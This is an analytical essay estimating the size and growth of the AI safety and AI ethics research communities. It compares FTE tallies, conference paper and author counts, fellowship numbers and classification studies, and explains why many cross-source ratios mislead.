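The submission columns aren't quite comparable. For 2025, AIES counted only papers that it sent out for review, while the FAccT totals include papers that the organisers rejected without review (52 in 2026). Adding the two conferences' submissions would also count some papers twice, since a paper that FAccT rejects in April can be resubmitted to AIES for October.

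Reviewer numbers are an unreliable count of people with expertise because they depend heavily on recruitment. FAccT's pool shrank in 2026 while its submissions rose by 21%, and the organisers wrote that they had found fewer reviewers than they wanted. At AIES, the committee more than tripled in 2025 while submissions rose by 60%. The organisers probably wanted to give each reviewer fewer papers, since the ethics community didn't triple in a year. Adding reviewers to authors would also count people twice, because FAccT requires people who submit papers to sign up to review.

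Attendance is the figure people are most likely to quote. The AI Index's *Artificial Intelligence Index Report 2025* (2025), an annual statistical survey from Stanford University, puts FAccT's 2024 attendance at about 690, including online participants. That is fewer than the number of papers submitted that year. Presumably, many researchers whose papers were rejected did not attend, and neither did many co-authors of accepted papers. Newer figures are hard to find. Our World in Data's (2026) attendance dataset, built from the next edition of the AI Index, covers eleven conferences but not FAccT.

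Author counts from accepted papers give a better idea of how many people take part in a year. The 16 papers in the talk sessions on the first day of AIES 2025 had 64 authors, an average of four per paper, with a range of one to ten. At that rate, the 456 papers that FAccT and AIES accepted in 2025 would have about 1,800 author credits. Counting each person only once might leave 1,500 people. This is more than twice the FAccT attendance figure, and it leaves out people whose papers were all rejected.

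It also leaves out most ethics research at computer-science conferences. Silva (2026), in *Whose Safety?*, classified 69,290 papers from ten conferences and found that 65.8% of the ethics papers appeared at general machine-learning and language-technology conferences. The rest appeared at the study's three ethics conferences, FAccT, AIES and the smaller EAAMO.

### Dedicated organisations

An estimator could also count the ethics side by organisation, using groups that exist mainly to study or campaign on AI's effects on people. The list might start with the AI Now Institute, Data & Society, the Distributed AI Research Institute, the Ada Lovelace Institute and the Algorithmic Justice League.

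AI Now, the Ada Lovelace Institute and the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence are on McAleese's safety list and would also belong on a list of ethics and fairness organizations. Their entries average about 18 FTEs. Twelve organizations with that average would total about 220 FTEs.

That 220 is only an illustration. McAleese's entries are meant to cover safety staff, so the number of people working on ethics could be quite different. The other nine bodies might also be much smaller than these three. Even a careful count from staff pages would be a lower bound for the ethics community, since it would leave out nearly all university departments, government offices and companies.

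Even with the same method on both sides, a tally of dedicated organisations finds a larger share of the safety community than of the ethics community, because safety researchers built many of their own institutes, while ethics researchers more often found jobs in existing departments. McAleese's count of 1,100 for safety is five times the 220 for ethics, but that ratio compares only the number of people each side employs in specialist bodies.

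Public directories of responsible-AI people and groups could add campaigners and consultants who never publish at conferences, but the directories would need the same cleaning as AI Watch. Surveys of AI governance professionals also include privacy lawyers, risk managers and compliance officers, many of whom apply rules to their employer's software and do no research. An estimator could reasonably report this group separately, but including it in a research total would make the ethics side look far larger than it is.

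### Counting authors on both sides

Roytburg and Miller's study comes closest to a single headcount of both communities, although they set out to measure how little the two collaborate. They began with 102,329 papers published from 2020 to 2025 at twelve venues. Four of the venues were general AI conferences, five were for language technology, and the other three were FAccT, AIES and a conference on secure and trustworthy machine learning.

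They wrote a list of 114 safety keywords and another of 102 ethics keywords, and kept the 11,831 papers that matched at least one. A language model then read each title and abstract and judged whether the paper's main contribution was to safety or ethics. This left 6,442 papers by 20,690 authors. Each paper got a score:

score = safety keywords matched / all keywords matched

Roytburg and Miller classified a paper with a score of 1 as pure safety, one with a score of 0 as pure ethics, and anything in between as mixed. They scored each author the same way, using all of that author's papers together.

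| | Safety only | Ethics only | Mixed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Papers | 2,874 | 2,959 | 609 | 6,442 |
| Authors | 9,634 | 7,264 | 3,792 | 20,690 |
| Authors with at least two papers | 1,233 | 1,003 | 2,328 | 4,564 |

By this count, there were 1.3 safety authors for every ethics author, or 1.2 counting only authors with at least two papers. The two fields had almost the same number of papers, so safety papers probably have more authors on average.

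The mixed authors make these ratios uncertain. They are 18% of all authors but 51% of those with two or more papers, because each additional paper is another chance to match a keyword from the other list. Someone who wrote nine papers on jailbreaks and mentioned misinformation in one of them would count as mixed. Counting all the mixed authors as ethics researchers would lower the ratio for all authors to 0.87, and counting them all as safety researchers would raise it to 1.85.

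Some keywords are also in a surprising category. "AI governance" and "AI regulation" are ethics terms, so a paper about a treaty on superintelligence could add to the ethics count, although McAleese would put its author on the non-technical safety list. "Explainability" is a safety term, though explaining a decision to a rejected loan applicant is a standard ethics topic.

Roytburg and Miller tested the keyword lists on papers whose subject they already knew. The lists caught 91% of the safety papers but only 80% of the ethics papers. If they missed authors at the same rates in the full collection, correcting for this would lower the ratio from 1.3 to about 1.2. The 2025 papers from NeurIPS and ICML, two of the largest machine-learning conferences, weren't available yet. Safety researchers publish heavily at both, so including those papers would raise the ratio.

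The study's main finding, based on the 4,564 authors with at least two papers, is that 83.1% of collaborations stay within one community. It shows that people who work only on safety rarely write papers with people who work only on ethics. But half the people in this network have a mixed record, and the finding doesn't show which community to put them in. An estimator who counts the two communities separately could therefore count many of them twice.

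### A narrower definition of safety

Silva used a definition of safety closer to the one in AI companies' risk policies, which covers misalignment, misuse, loss of control and catastrophic risk in highly capable systems. Silva put papers on making ordinary models robust, or on explaining their outputs, in a separate "reliability" class. A language model sorted the papers by title and abstract, then rechecked the likely safety and ethics papers and dropped those where safety or ethics was only a minor concern. This left 4,226 ethics papers and 2,182 safety papers, or about two ethics papers for every safety paper.

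Silva also compared the new classification with Roytburg and Miller's labels for 4,317 papers. It classified 81% of their ethics papers as ethics, but only about 26% of their safety papers, which included work on explainability, as safety. Most of the other safety papers were classified as reliability research or ordinary machine learning.

Silva doesn't count authors, but applying these percentages to Roytburg and Miller's author counts gives a crude estimate of how those counts would change. Keeping 26% of the 9,634 safety authors leaves about 2,500, and keeping 81% of the 7,264 ethics authors leaves about 5,900. The ratio of safety to ethics authors falls from 1.3 to about 0.4. This assumes that authors change category at the same rate as papers, which may well be wrong, but the direction of the change is hard to doubt.

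Even Silva's safety papers are mostly not directly about catastrophe. Interpretability, red-teaming and training models to behave well account for 72% of them. Only 28 papers in six years dealt mainly with controlling misaligned models, scheming and deception, dangerous-capability tests or biological risk. A count limited to those topics would find almost no safety community, which would be misleading because much of this work is published in company reports and on websites.

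The ethics total depends just as much on how the field is defined. It includes 949 papers on privacy, a topic that accounts for almost half of ethics papers at NeurIPS and ICML. Some of these privacy researchers may study the mathematics of protecting data and have no connection with FAccT. Without the privacy papers, the ethics total falls to 3,277, and there are two safety papers for every three on ethics.

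| Measure, 2020 to 2025 | Safety | Ethics | Safety per ethics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Papers, Roytburg and Miller | 2,874 | 2,959 | 0.97 |
| Authors, Roytburg and Miller | 9,634 | 7,264 | 1.3 |
| Authors with at least two papers | 1,233 | 1,003 | 1.2 |
| The same, with mixed authors counted on both sides | 3,561 | 3,331 | 1.07 |
| Papers, Silva | 2,182 | 4,226 | 0.52 |
| Papers, Silva, without privacy | 2,182 | 3,277 | 0.67 |
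| Authors, adjusted to Silva's definition | about 2,500 | about 5,900 | about 0.4 |

Most of the variation comes from the definition of safety, since the rows using the broad definition are all fairly close to 1 and the others are all well below it. The lower rows are probably more relevant for comparison with headcounts such as McAleese's, because their definition is nearer to his. But they combine six years of papers, and safety was much smaller at the start. For 2025 alone, Silva found slightly more safety papers (1,282) than ethics papers (1,213).

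The AI Index also reports 1,278 papers on "responsible AI" at leading conferences in 2024. That label can cover safety as well as ethics, so the figure shouldn't be used as a count for either field alone.

### From authors to working time

An author count is much higher than an FTE count, mainly because most authors contribute very little. One fairness paper at AIES 2025 had ten authors. If two people spent half a year on a paper like that and the other eight spent two weeks each, it would take about 1.3 years of work, but the author count would be ten.

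In Roytburg and Miller's data, 6,261 of the 7,264 ethics-only authors (86%) had one paper in six years, compared with 87% on the safety side. Many of these people must have been students who moved on, or specialists in other fields who helped with a single project.

A rough conversion treats the two kinds of author differently:

FTEs = (one-paper authors × years spent on the paper) / 6 + (repeat authors × share of their time)

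Dividing by six spreads each single paper over the study's six years. The table below also uses invented time shares, assigning half of each mixed author's time to each side.

| Time on a single paper | Repeat authors' share of time | Ethics FTEs | Safety FTEs, broad definition |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 month | 25% | about 640 | about 730 |
| 3 months | 50% | about 1,375 | about 1,580 |
| 6 months | 100% | about 2,750 | about 3,160 |

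The middle row gives more than twice as many safety FTEs as the roughly 600 technical FTEs in *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025*. The broader definition probably explains most of that gap, but the invented time shares could also be too high, which would make the ethics figure too high as well. The conversion also assumes that every repeat author was active for all six years, which can't be true.

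The conference data are consistent with an ethics community of anywhere from several hundred to nearly 3,000 FTEs. Conferences miss some people in the field, so a figure in the low thousands is a sensible guess, but it is too uncertain to quote as a count.

The time shares would be fairly easy to improve. Roytburg and Miller have released their dataset, so someone could draw 200 authors at random from each side and ask how they spent the past month. That would replace the weakest part of the calculation with survey data, although people who had left the field might be less likely to reply.

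### Books, law and journals

These author counts include a student who helped with one fairness paper at a machine-learning conference, but none of them include a law professor who has spent six years on automated welfare decisions and written a book and four law-review articles about them.

It is hard to know how many people are in the professor's position. For *AI safety* (2020), Juric, Sandic and Brcic searched publication databases for work on AI safety, ethics and policy up to 2019. Conference papers made up 48% of the results and journal articles 40%, with reviews, books and book chapters making up most of the rest. A count based on conferences would therefore have missed about half the documents. They don't give the split for ethics alone, but the conference share could well be lower there, since philosophers and lawyers usually publish in journals and books.

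Even FAccT, which tries to attract every relevant discipline, publishes fairly little law and philosophy. Of the 325 papers accepted in 2026, 30 were mainly about law and policy and another 30 about moral and political foundations. The largest group, 115 papers, was about evaluating systems. FAccT also lets authors present a paper without publishing it in the proceedings, because in some fields a conference publication would stop them from publishing the work in a journal. Counts based only on the proceedings will miss those papers.

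Conference data also miss a lot of safety research, and nobody knows which field they undercount more. More people probably write for law and philosophy journals than for safety websites, which would make the ethics community larger relative to safety than the ratios in the table suggest, but this is a guess.

### Comparisons that don't work

The most common mistake is to take each community's count from whatever source is handy, without checking that the two counts measure the same thing. Comparing McAleese's 1,100 safety FTEs with the 690 people who attended FAccT in 2024 makes the safety community look 1.6 times as large as the ethics community. Comparing the same 1,100 with Roytburg and Miller's 7,264 ethics authors makes the ethics community look nearly seven times as large. Neither ratio shows the communities' relative size, because FTEs, conference attendees and authors are different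 units.

The first compares a year of full-time work with attendance at an event that lasts a few days. The attendance count includes a student who watched one session online but leaves out a full-time ethics researcher who couldn't get a visa. The second compares working time at a list of organisations in 2025 with everyone named as an author on a paper over six years.

Attendance at general conferences is no better for estimating the number of safety researchers. NeurIPS had about 26,400 registrants in 2025, 38 times FAccT's 2024 attendance. But Roytburg and Miller counted only about 7% of NeurIPS papers as safety or ethics, so nearly everyone there was working on something else.

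Ratios are only worth calculating when both numbers have the same unit, cover the same years and come from the same kind of source. Comparing papers with papers, or authors with authors, within a single study meets these conditions. Roytburg and Miller's safety figure and Silva's ethics figure are both counts of conference papers, but they would not give a useful ratio because their definitions and lists of conferences differ.

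## Measuring how fast each community grew after 2022

McAleese's technical count went from 300 FTEs in 2022 to about 600 in 2025. The yearly rate comes from a standard formula:

annual growth = (later count / earlier count)^(1 / number of years) − 1

The formula gives growth of 26% a year with the revised 2025 total of 604, and 27% with the original total of 620. But it assumes that both counts measured the same thing. McAleese found far more organisations the second time, and many of the additions were already running in 2022. A growth rate means little unless both counts use the same inclusion rule and an equally thorough search for organisations. The same 604 FTEs imply growth of anywhere from 16% to 66% a year, depending on how one fills in the figure for 2022.

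### What changed between the two technical lists

Before rounding, McAleese's 2022 total was 277, so the increase was 327. Matching the rows of the two tables shows where it came from.

| | Technical FTEs |
|---|---|
| 2022 total | 277 |
| "Other" row, which the 2025 table doesn't have | −80 |
| Net change at the 21 organisations on the 2022 list | +26 |
| Organisations founded by 2022 but missing from the first list | +143 |
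| Organisations founded later | +238 |
| 2025 total | 604 |

The organisations on the first list hardly grew. Their net gain of 26 FTEs equals the rise at Apart Research, from 4 to 30, and the other twenty had a combined 193 in both years. Anthropic gained 25 and Google DeepMind 10, but three groups with a total of 28 closed, and the Center for Human-Compatible AI (CHAI) fell from 25 to 10. Some of these changes are probably estimation error. For example, CHAI would have lost only 7 if McAleese had used the insider's figure of 18.

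Most of the real growth was at new organisations. The UK AI Security Institute, METR and Goodfire account for 110 of the 238 FTEs in that row.

Counting all 143 FTEs at older organisations as growth overstates the rate, because only some of these people joined after 2022. Others were already doing the same work that year, and a few may have been in the "Other" row. The 143 include 20 at the Stanford Center for AI Safety, which dates from 2018, and 20 at the training programme MATS, which dates from 2021.

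They also affect how accurate McAleese's earlier forecast looks. According to *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025*, the curve fitted in 2022 predicted 484 technical FTEs for 2025, about 20% below the new count. Without the 143, the new count would be 461, slightly under the forecast, so the field may not have grown faster than predicted.

### Reconstructing 2022 from the 2025 list

One way to use the same list for both dates is to backcast, which means estimating the figure for an earlier year from a list compiled later. The 2025 table gives each organisation's founding year and present size, but not its size in between, so anyone making a backcast has to assume how that size changed.

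McAleese's 2025 model uses the simplest assumption, that every organisation has had its present size since it was founded, as McAleese confirmed in the LessWrong comments. The organisations founded by 2022, including three that later closed, total 386 FTEs. Growth from 386 to 604 FTEs is 16% a year, or 15% using the original version of the table, which lists Apart twice.

This method overestimates the number of researchers in earlier years. It puts 40 people at Anthropic in 2022, although McAleese estimated 15 at the time. It also gives Google DeepMind 30 safety researchers in 2010, the year the company was founded. For 2015, the table implies 56 FTEs, more than half of them at DeepMind. A reader who was around then remembered at most 30 people working on existential risk from AI, and McAleese agreed that the model's figure was too high.

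The constant-size assumption also explains much of the upward revision of past figures. The 2025 table gives 108 technical FTEs for 2016, more than twice the earlier figure, only because it includes groups that started that year, such as OpenAI and CHAI, at their full size from their first day.

McAleese's 2022 model grew each organisation in a straight line from zero instead. Applied to the 2025 table, that means:

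size in 2022 = present size × (2022 − founding year) / (2025 − founding year)

Anthropic, founded in 2021 and now at 40, would have had 40 × 1/4, or 10, in 2022. The total for 2022 is about 132, which implies growth of 66% a year. This errs in the other direction, because every organisation founded in 2022 counts as zero. Apart, FAR and Conjecture all started that year, and McAleese estimated at the time that they already had 24 people between them. In the 2025 comments, McAleese described the old model slightly differently, with each organisation starting at one FTE. That version gives about 158 for 2022 and growth of 56% a year.

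A better backcast would use McAleese's 2022 estimates where they exist. These cover 197 FTEs at named organisations. It would still need an assumption about the 2022 size of older organisations missing from that list. If they already had their present 143 FTEs, the 2022 total is 340 and growth is 21% a year. If they had half that, the total is about 270 and growth is 31% a year. The range is still wide, but both ends now use plausible assumptions.

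Founding dates can be wrong too. The 2022 list had two researchers at the Alignment of Complex Systems group in Prague, but the 2025 table lists the group as ACS and gives its founding year as 2023. A backcast using the table's date would leave those two researchers out of the 2022 count. The error is tiny here, but it would matter for a large organisation that changed its name or split from another.

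McAleese's published rate of 21% happens to match the low end of this range, but it comes from a curve fitted to the whole period from 2010 to 2025, using the constant-size model, so it isn't an estimate of growth since 2022.

The same model gives 386 FTEs in 2022, 522 in 2023, 580 in 2024 and 604 in 2025. Annual growth appears to fall from 35% to 4%, and one reader asked whether the curve was flattening. McAleese replied that it was only September and that the list didn't yet include all of 2025's new organisations. The slowdown is also doubtful because the method assigns all of an organisation's staff to its founding year. If Anthropic had hired 20 safety researchers in 2025, they would have appeared as growth in 2021.

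### Non-technical work

The rounded non-technical totals, 100 and 489, imply growth of 70% a year. *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* gives about 30%, from a straight line fitted to the years since 2010. A straight line adds the same number of people each year to a growing total, so its percentage growth rate falls over time, and the 30% must be some kind of average.

The table below applies the same methods to both lists.

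| Method for the 2022 figure | Technical, 2022 to 2025 | Growth a year | Non-technical, 2022 to 2025 | Growth a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rounded total published in 2022 | 300 to 604 | 26% | 100 to 489 | 70% |
| Unrounded total | 277 to 604 | 30% | 86 to 489 | 78% |
| 2025 list, constant size | 386 to 604 | 16% | 294 to 489 | 18% |
| 2025 list, grown from zero | 132 to 604 | 66% | 145 to 489 | 50% |
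| 2022 estimates, plus missed organisations at present size | 340 to 604 | 21% | 204 to 489 | 34% |
| The same, with missed organisations at half size | about 270 to 604 | 31% | 140 to 489 | 52% |

In the last two rows, which seem the most reasonable, non-technical work grew faster than technical work. A commenter on LessWrong had concluded the opposite from McAleese's graphs. The non-technical organisations on the first list grew from 76 FTEs to 166, unlike the technical ones. Some of the growth also came from government, with the European AI Office and the British and American institutes making up 85 of the 195 FTEs at organisations founded after 2022.

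Some of the 166 is doubtful, because the disputed entry for the Leverhulme Centre rose from 4 to 25. But counting Leverhulme, AI Now and the Ada Lovelace Institute as ethics organisations at both dates changes the last two rates only from 34% and 52% to 37% and 53%. A disputed boundary has little effect on a growth rate if it is drawn the same way at both dates, but leaving an organisation out in 2022 and including it three years later distorts the rate.

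Google Scholar profile tags are a second measure. McAleese found 45 researchers with the tag "AI governance" in 2022 and over 300 in 2025, a rise of about 88% a year. Researchers choose their own tags, so someone who had already studied technology regulation for a decade could simply add this one, and people who leave the subject have little reason to delete it. The rise is good evidence that the label became more popular, and probably an upper limit on the growth in the number of researchers. Checking how many of the 300 had published on the subject before 2022 would separate newcomers from existing researchers who adopted the label.

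How neglected each field is also depends on how fast the rest of AI is growing. The same LessWrong commenter estimated that capabilities research, which makes AI systems more powerful, was growing 30% to 40% a year, citing hiring at OpenAI and a doubling of machine-learning papers every two years. If that is right, technical safety has grown no faster than capabilities research.

### Fellowships

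Many people now enter the field through fellowships, short programmes that pair them with experienced researchers. One estimate from spring 2026 is that between 2,000 and 2,500 people will finish technical fellowships in 2026, more than three times the 604 technical FTEs on McAleese's list. Governance fellowships might add several hundred more. The programmes are still expanding. MATS (2026), for example, has moved to three fellowships a year and ran its first autumn cohort from late September to early December.

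Counting each fellow as an additional full-time researcher would overstate the total. The MATS autumn programme lasts ten weeks. If every fellowship were that long and full-time, 2,000 to 2,500 fellows would supply about 385 to 480 full-time equivalents over the year. Some fellows are also counted more than once. In a set of 647 profiles from nine fellowships, about a fifth of the fellows had done at least one other fellowship, and 11% had gone on to another afterwards.

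What matters for growth is how many stay:

next year's workforce = this year's workforce − leavers + fellows and others who find work in the field

MATS reports that 80% of its alumni from before 2025 went on to work in AI safety. A quick analysis of the 647 profiles produced a similar figure, but it had no formal definition of working in AI safety. MATS is one of the most selective programmes, so its graduates probably do better than those of most other programmes.

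An 80% rate across the whole 2026 intake would add 1,600 to 2,000 people and more than triple McAleese's technical list in a year. Nothing in recent years suggests these organisations could hire so many. If they grew by 25% while losing a tenth of their staff (an invented rate), they would need about 210 recruits, or roughly one fellow in ten. Many of the other fellows might start doctorates, work on safety at organisations that aren't on the list, or leave the field. Until someone follows a whole cohort for a couple of years, the number of fellows measures interest and training capacity but is a poor forecast of the workforce.

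### Ethics papers

The ethics community does not have two headcounts to compare, so its growth has to be estimated from paper counts. In Silva's data, FAccT had 174 papers in 2022 and 206 in 2025, which is growth of 6% a year.

The result depends heavily on the starting year. FAccT had 74 papers in 2021 and 144 in 2023, which was fewer than in 2022. Its growth is 20% a year if measured from 2023, but 6% if measured from 2022. AIES grew from 105 papers in 2022 to 238 in 2025, or 31% a year. Organisers also decide how many papers to accept, so a rise in accepted papers does not show that the community grew by the same proportion. In 2026, FAccT's submissions rose by 21% and its acceptances by 49%.

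Counting papers across all ten conferences in Silva's data avoids depending on any one conference. Safety papers rose from 34 in 2020 to 1,282 in 2025, and ethics papers rose from 318 to 1,213.

The figures for 2022 aren't printed, but the totals give a range. Subtracting the other years leaves 126 safety papers for 2021 and 2022 together. If the number never fell from one year to the next, between 63 and 92 of those were from 2022. Ethics papers made up 5% to 7% of accepted papers throughout, or roughly 430 to 600 in 2022.

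| Year | All papers | Safety | Ethics |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | 6,946 | 34 (0.5%) | 318 (4.6%) |
| 2022 | 8,633 | 63 to 92 | about 430 to 600 |
| 2023 | 10,736 | 160 (1.5%) | not printed |
| 2024 | 14,513 | 580 (4.0%) | not printed |
| 2025 | 20,160 | 1,282 (6.4%) | 1,213 (6.0%) |
| Growth a year from 2022 | 33% | about 140% to 170% | about 26% to 41% |

Ethics papers therefore grew about as fast as the conferences did, while safety papers more than doubled every year. The AI Index recorded a much smaller change for "responsible AI", a category that can include both. Its count at leading conferences rose by 286, from 992 papers in 2023 to 1,278 in 2024, while Silva's safety class alone gained 420. The two projects cover different conferences and define their subjects differently, so the gap doesn't show which is wrong, but it is a reason not to treat either growth rate as a fact about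 the field.

### How reliable the classification is

In the first stage, the language model classified doubtful papers as safety or ethics. The second stage removed papers in which safety or ethics was only a side note, reducing the safety papers from 3,172 to 2,182 and the ethics papers from 5,202 to 4,226.

Silva reran samples through a model from a different family. The two models agreed 98% of the time on whether to keep a paper at the first stage and 85% of the time at the second, where high agreement is easier to reach because most papers pass. Cohen's kappa, which is 0 when agreement is no better than chance and 1 when it is perfect, was 0.89 for the first stage and only 0.46 for the second. One author then reviewed the disagreements and supported the original model in 29 of 34 second-stage cases but only 12 of 30 first-stage cases. In the other 18 first-stage cases, the original model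 had kept a paper it should have dropped.

The weaker second stage strongly affects the estimated growth rate. Silva reports that the confirmed share was about 1.5 to 2 percentage points below the first-stage share in every year, and offers this as evidence that the trend is real. The trend is real, but its size depends on which papers are counted. If the gap was 1.5 points throughout, safety's first-stage share rose about fourfold, from about 2% in 2020 to 7.9% in 2025, while its confirmed share rose thirteenfold. On the same assumption, the number of first-stage safety papers roughly doubled each year after 2022, growing somewhat more slowly than the number of confirmed ones.

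For 2020, the model removed about three-quarters of the possible safety papers because they treated safety as a side note. For 2025, it removed about a fifth. Researchers may have become more committed to safety, as Silva suggests, or they may have learned to mention it in the first sentence of their abstracts.

### Papers and people

Safety papers grew several times faster than any plausible count of safety researchers. The three quantities that connect them are:

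papers = authors × papers per author / authors per paper

The number of papers counted can rise without any new researchers if existing researchers write more, work in smaller teams, or change where they publish. Silva left out workshops, journals, preprints and company reports, so a safety researcher who used to post on the Alignment Forum and now publishes a paper at NeurIPS goes from zero papers to one in Silva's count.

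But these effects can't explain everything. If the people on McAleese's technical lists had written all the safety papers, their output would have risen from about 0.3 main-track papers per FTE in 2022 to 2.1 in 2025. The 2025 figure isn't believable, because most papers have several authors and the FTE count includes the staff of training programmes. A large part of the 1,282 papers must come from people who aren't on the lists, such as university machine-learning groups that took up safety topics. Most authors in Roytburg and Miller's related dataset appear only once, which fits with many researchers working in the field only briefly.

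The same caution applies to ethics. A 30% rise in papers might mean 30% more researchers, or the same researchers writing for faster-growing conferences.

### Testing for relabelling

Some of the rise in safety papers could come from researchers whose subject was relabelled. This is likely for research on attacks against models, because Silva's definitions count an attack that fools an image classifier as reliability research but an attack on a language model as safety. A researcher who studied the first in 2021 and the second in 2024 would add to the growth of safety without changing speciality.

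Relabelling of this kind can't account for the whole rise. Over the six years, 549 safety papers were about red-teaming or adversarial robustness. Even if all of them appeared in 2025 and were old work under a new name, that would leave 733 safety papers in 2025, at least eight times the total for 2022. Interpretability papers may also include relabelled work, since work on explaining models can easily change its label. Removing the 2025 papers on interpretability and related work, about 417 in all, would still leave 316, more than three times the highest possible total for 2022. These assumptions greatly overstate how much work was relabelled.

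It could still account for much of the growth. When Silva reclassified papers that Roytburg and Miller had called safety (apart from those on explainability), 31% went to reliability and 32% to general machine learning. Many researchers in those areas could therefore move into the narrower safety class by switching to language models. One test would be to add the reliability papers to the safety papers in each year. If the combined total grew only as fast as the conferences, most of the growth in safety would be due to people in related areas changing the name or focus of their work. Silva plans to release the data, which should make this test possible.

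Relabelling from ethics to safety looks much less common. If fairness researchers had started calling their work safety, the share of safety papers that mention harm to people should have grown, but it barely changed, from 10.6% in 2020 to 2022 to 11.3% in 2023 to 2025. Only 8.8% of safety papers used ethics vocabulary. Of 254 papers focused on race, three described the harm in terms of safety, even though some of the 254 studied how safety measures hurt speakers of African American English.

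### Whether safety grew at the expense of ethics

Roytburg and Miller use the term "distraction argument" for the complaint that safety draws people and money away from work on present harms. Swoboda, Uuk, Lauwaert and colleagues (2025), in *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, name Timnit Gebru, Melanie Mitchell and Nick Clegg among those who have made it. Silva goes further and argues that safety has overshadowed ethics through political and financial influence.

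The number of ethics papers nearly quadrupled between 2020 and 2025, and their share of all papers was also higher at the end of that period. But their share of the two fields' combined output fell from 90% to 49%, because the number of safety papers grew faster. Someone who cares about which field leads the discussion of AI's dangers could reasonably call that a loss for ethics.

There are some signs that safety's growth drew papers away from ethics. Ethics averaged 6.4% of papers from 2021 to 2024 and fell to 6.0% in 2025. If it had kept that average, it would have had about 75 more papers in 2025 than it did, or about 200 more at 7%, the top of its range. Safety gained 702 papers that year. So even if safety's growth caused the whole shortfall, between a tenth and just over a quarter of its new papers would otherwise have been in ethics, and the rest came from other parts of machine learning.

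Silva also reports that ethics fell to 4.2% of papers at the machine-learning and language-technology conferences. The average for the previous five years, calculated from the published totals, was 4.1%, so the fall must have been from a recent high point. The proportion of ethics papers at the three specialist conferences also fell, from 40% to 32%, so ethics researchers didn't withdraw to their own venues.

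Funding could have shifted even if paper counts didn't. The little evidence available is from 2023, when public concern about extinction first surged. That August, the Ford Foundation gave the Algorithmic Justice League $1.33 million over three years, after a five-year grant of $570,000 in 2021. It gave the Distributed AI Research Institute $1.1 million over two years, after a three-year grant of $1 million. In November, ten American foundations announced more than $200 million for work on AI's present harms. These commitments predate the steepest rise in safety papers, and they may reflect earlier priorities because foundations take months to decide on grants.

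Even so, ethics might have grown faster than the conferences without the safety boom. Students who would once have studied fairness may have chosen interpretability instead, and a count of ethics papers can't measure that loss. Some companies also closed their ethics teams during these years, though mostly for reasons with no visible connection to safety research.

Tracking individual authors would help test the displacement claim. Using Roytburg and Miller's data, someone could count how many people who published only on ethics from 2020 to 2022 had switched to safety by 2025 and how many had stopped publishing on either, then count how many had moved from safety to ethics. Many moves to safety and few to ethics would support the claim far better than growth in both fields does. This method would still miss the students, so someone would have to ask them what they had turned down.
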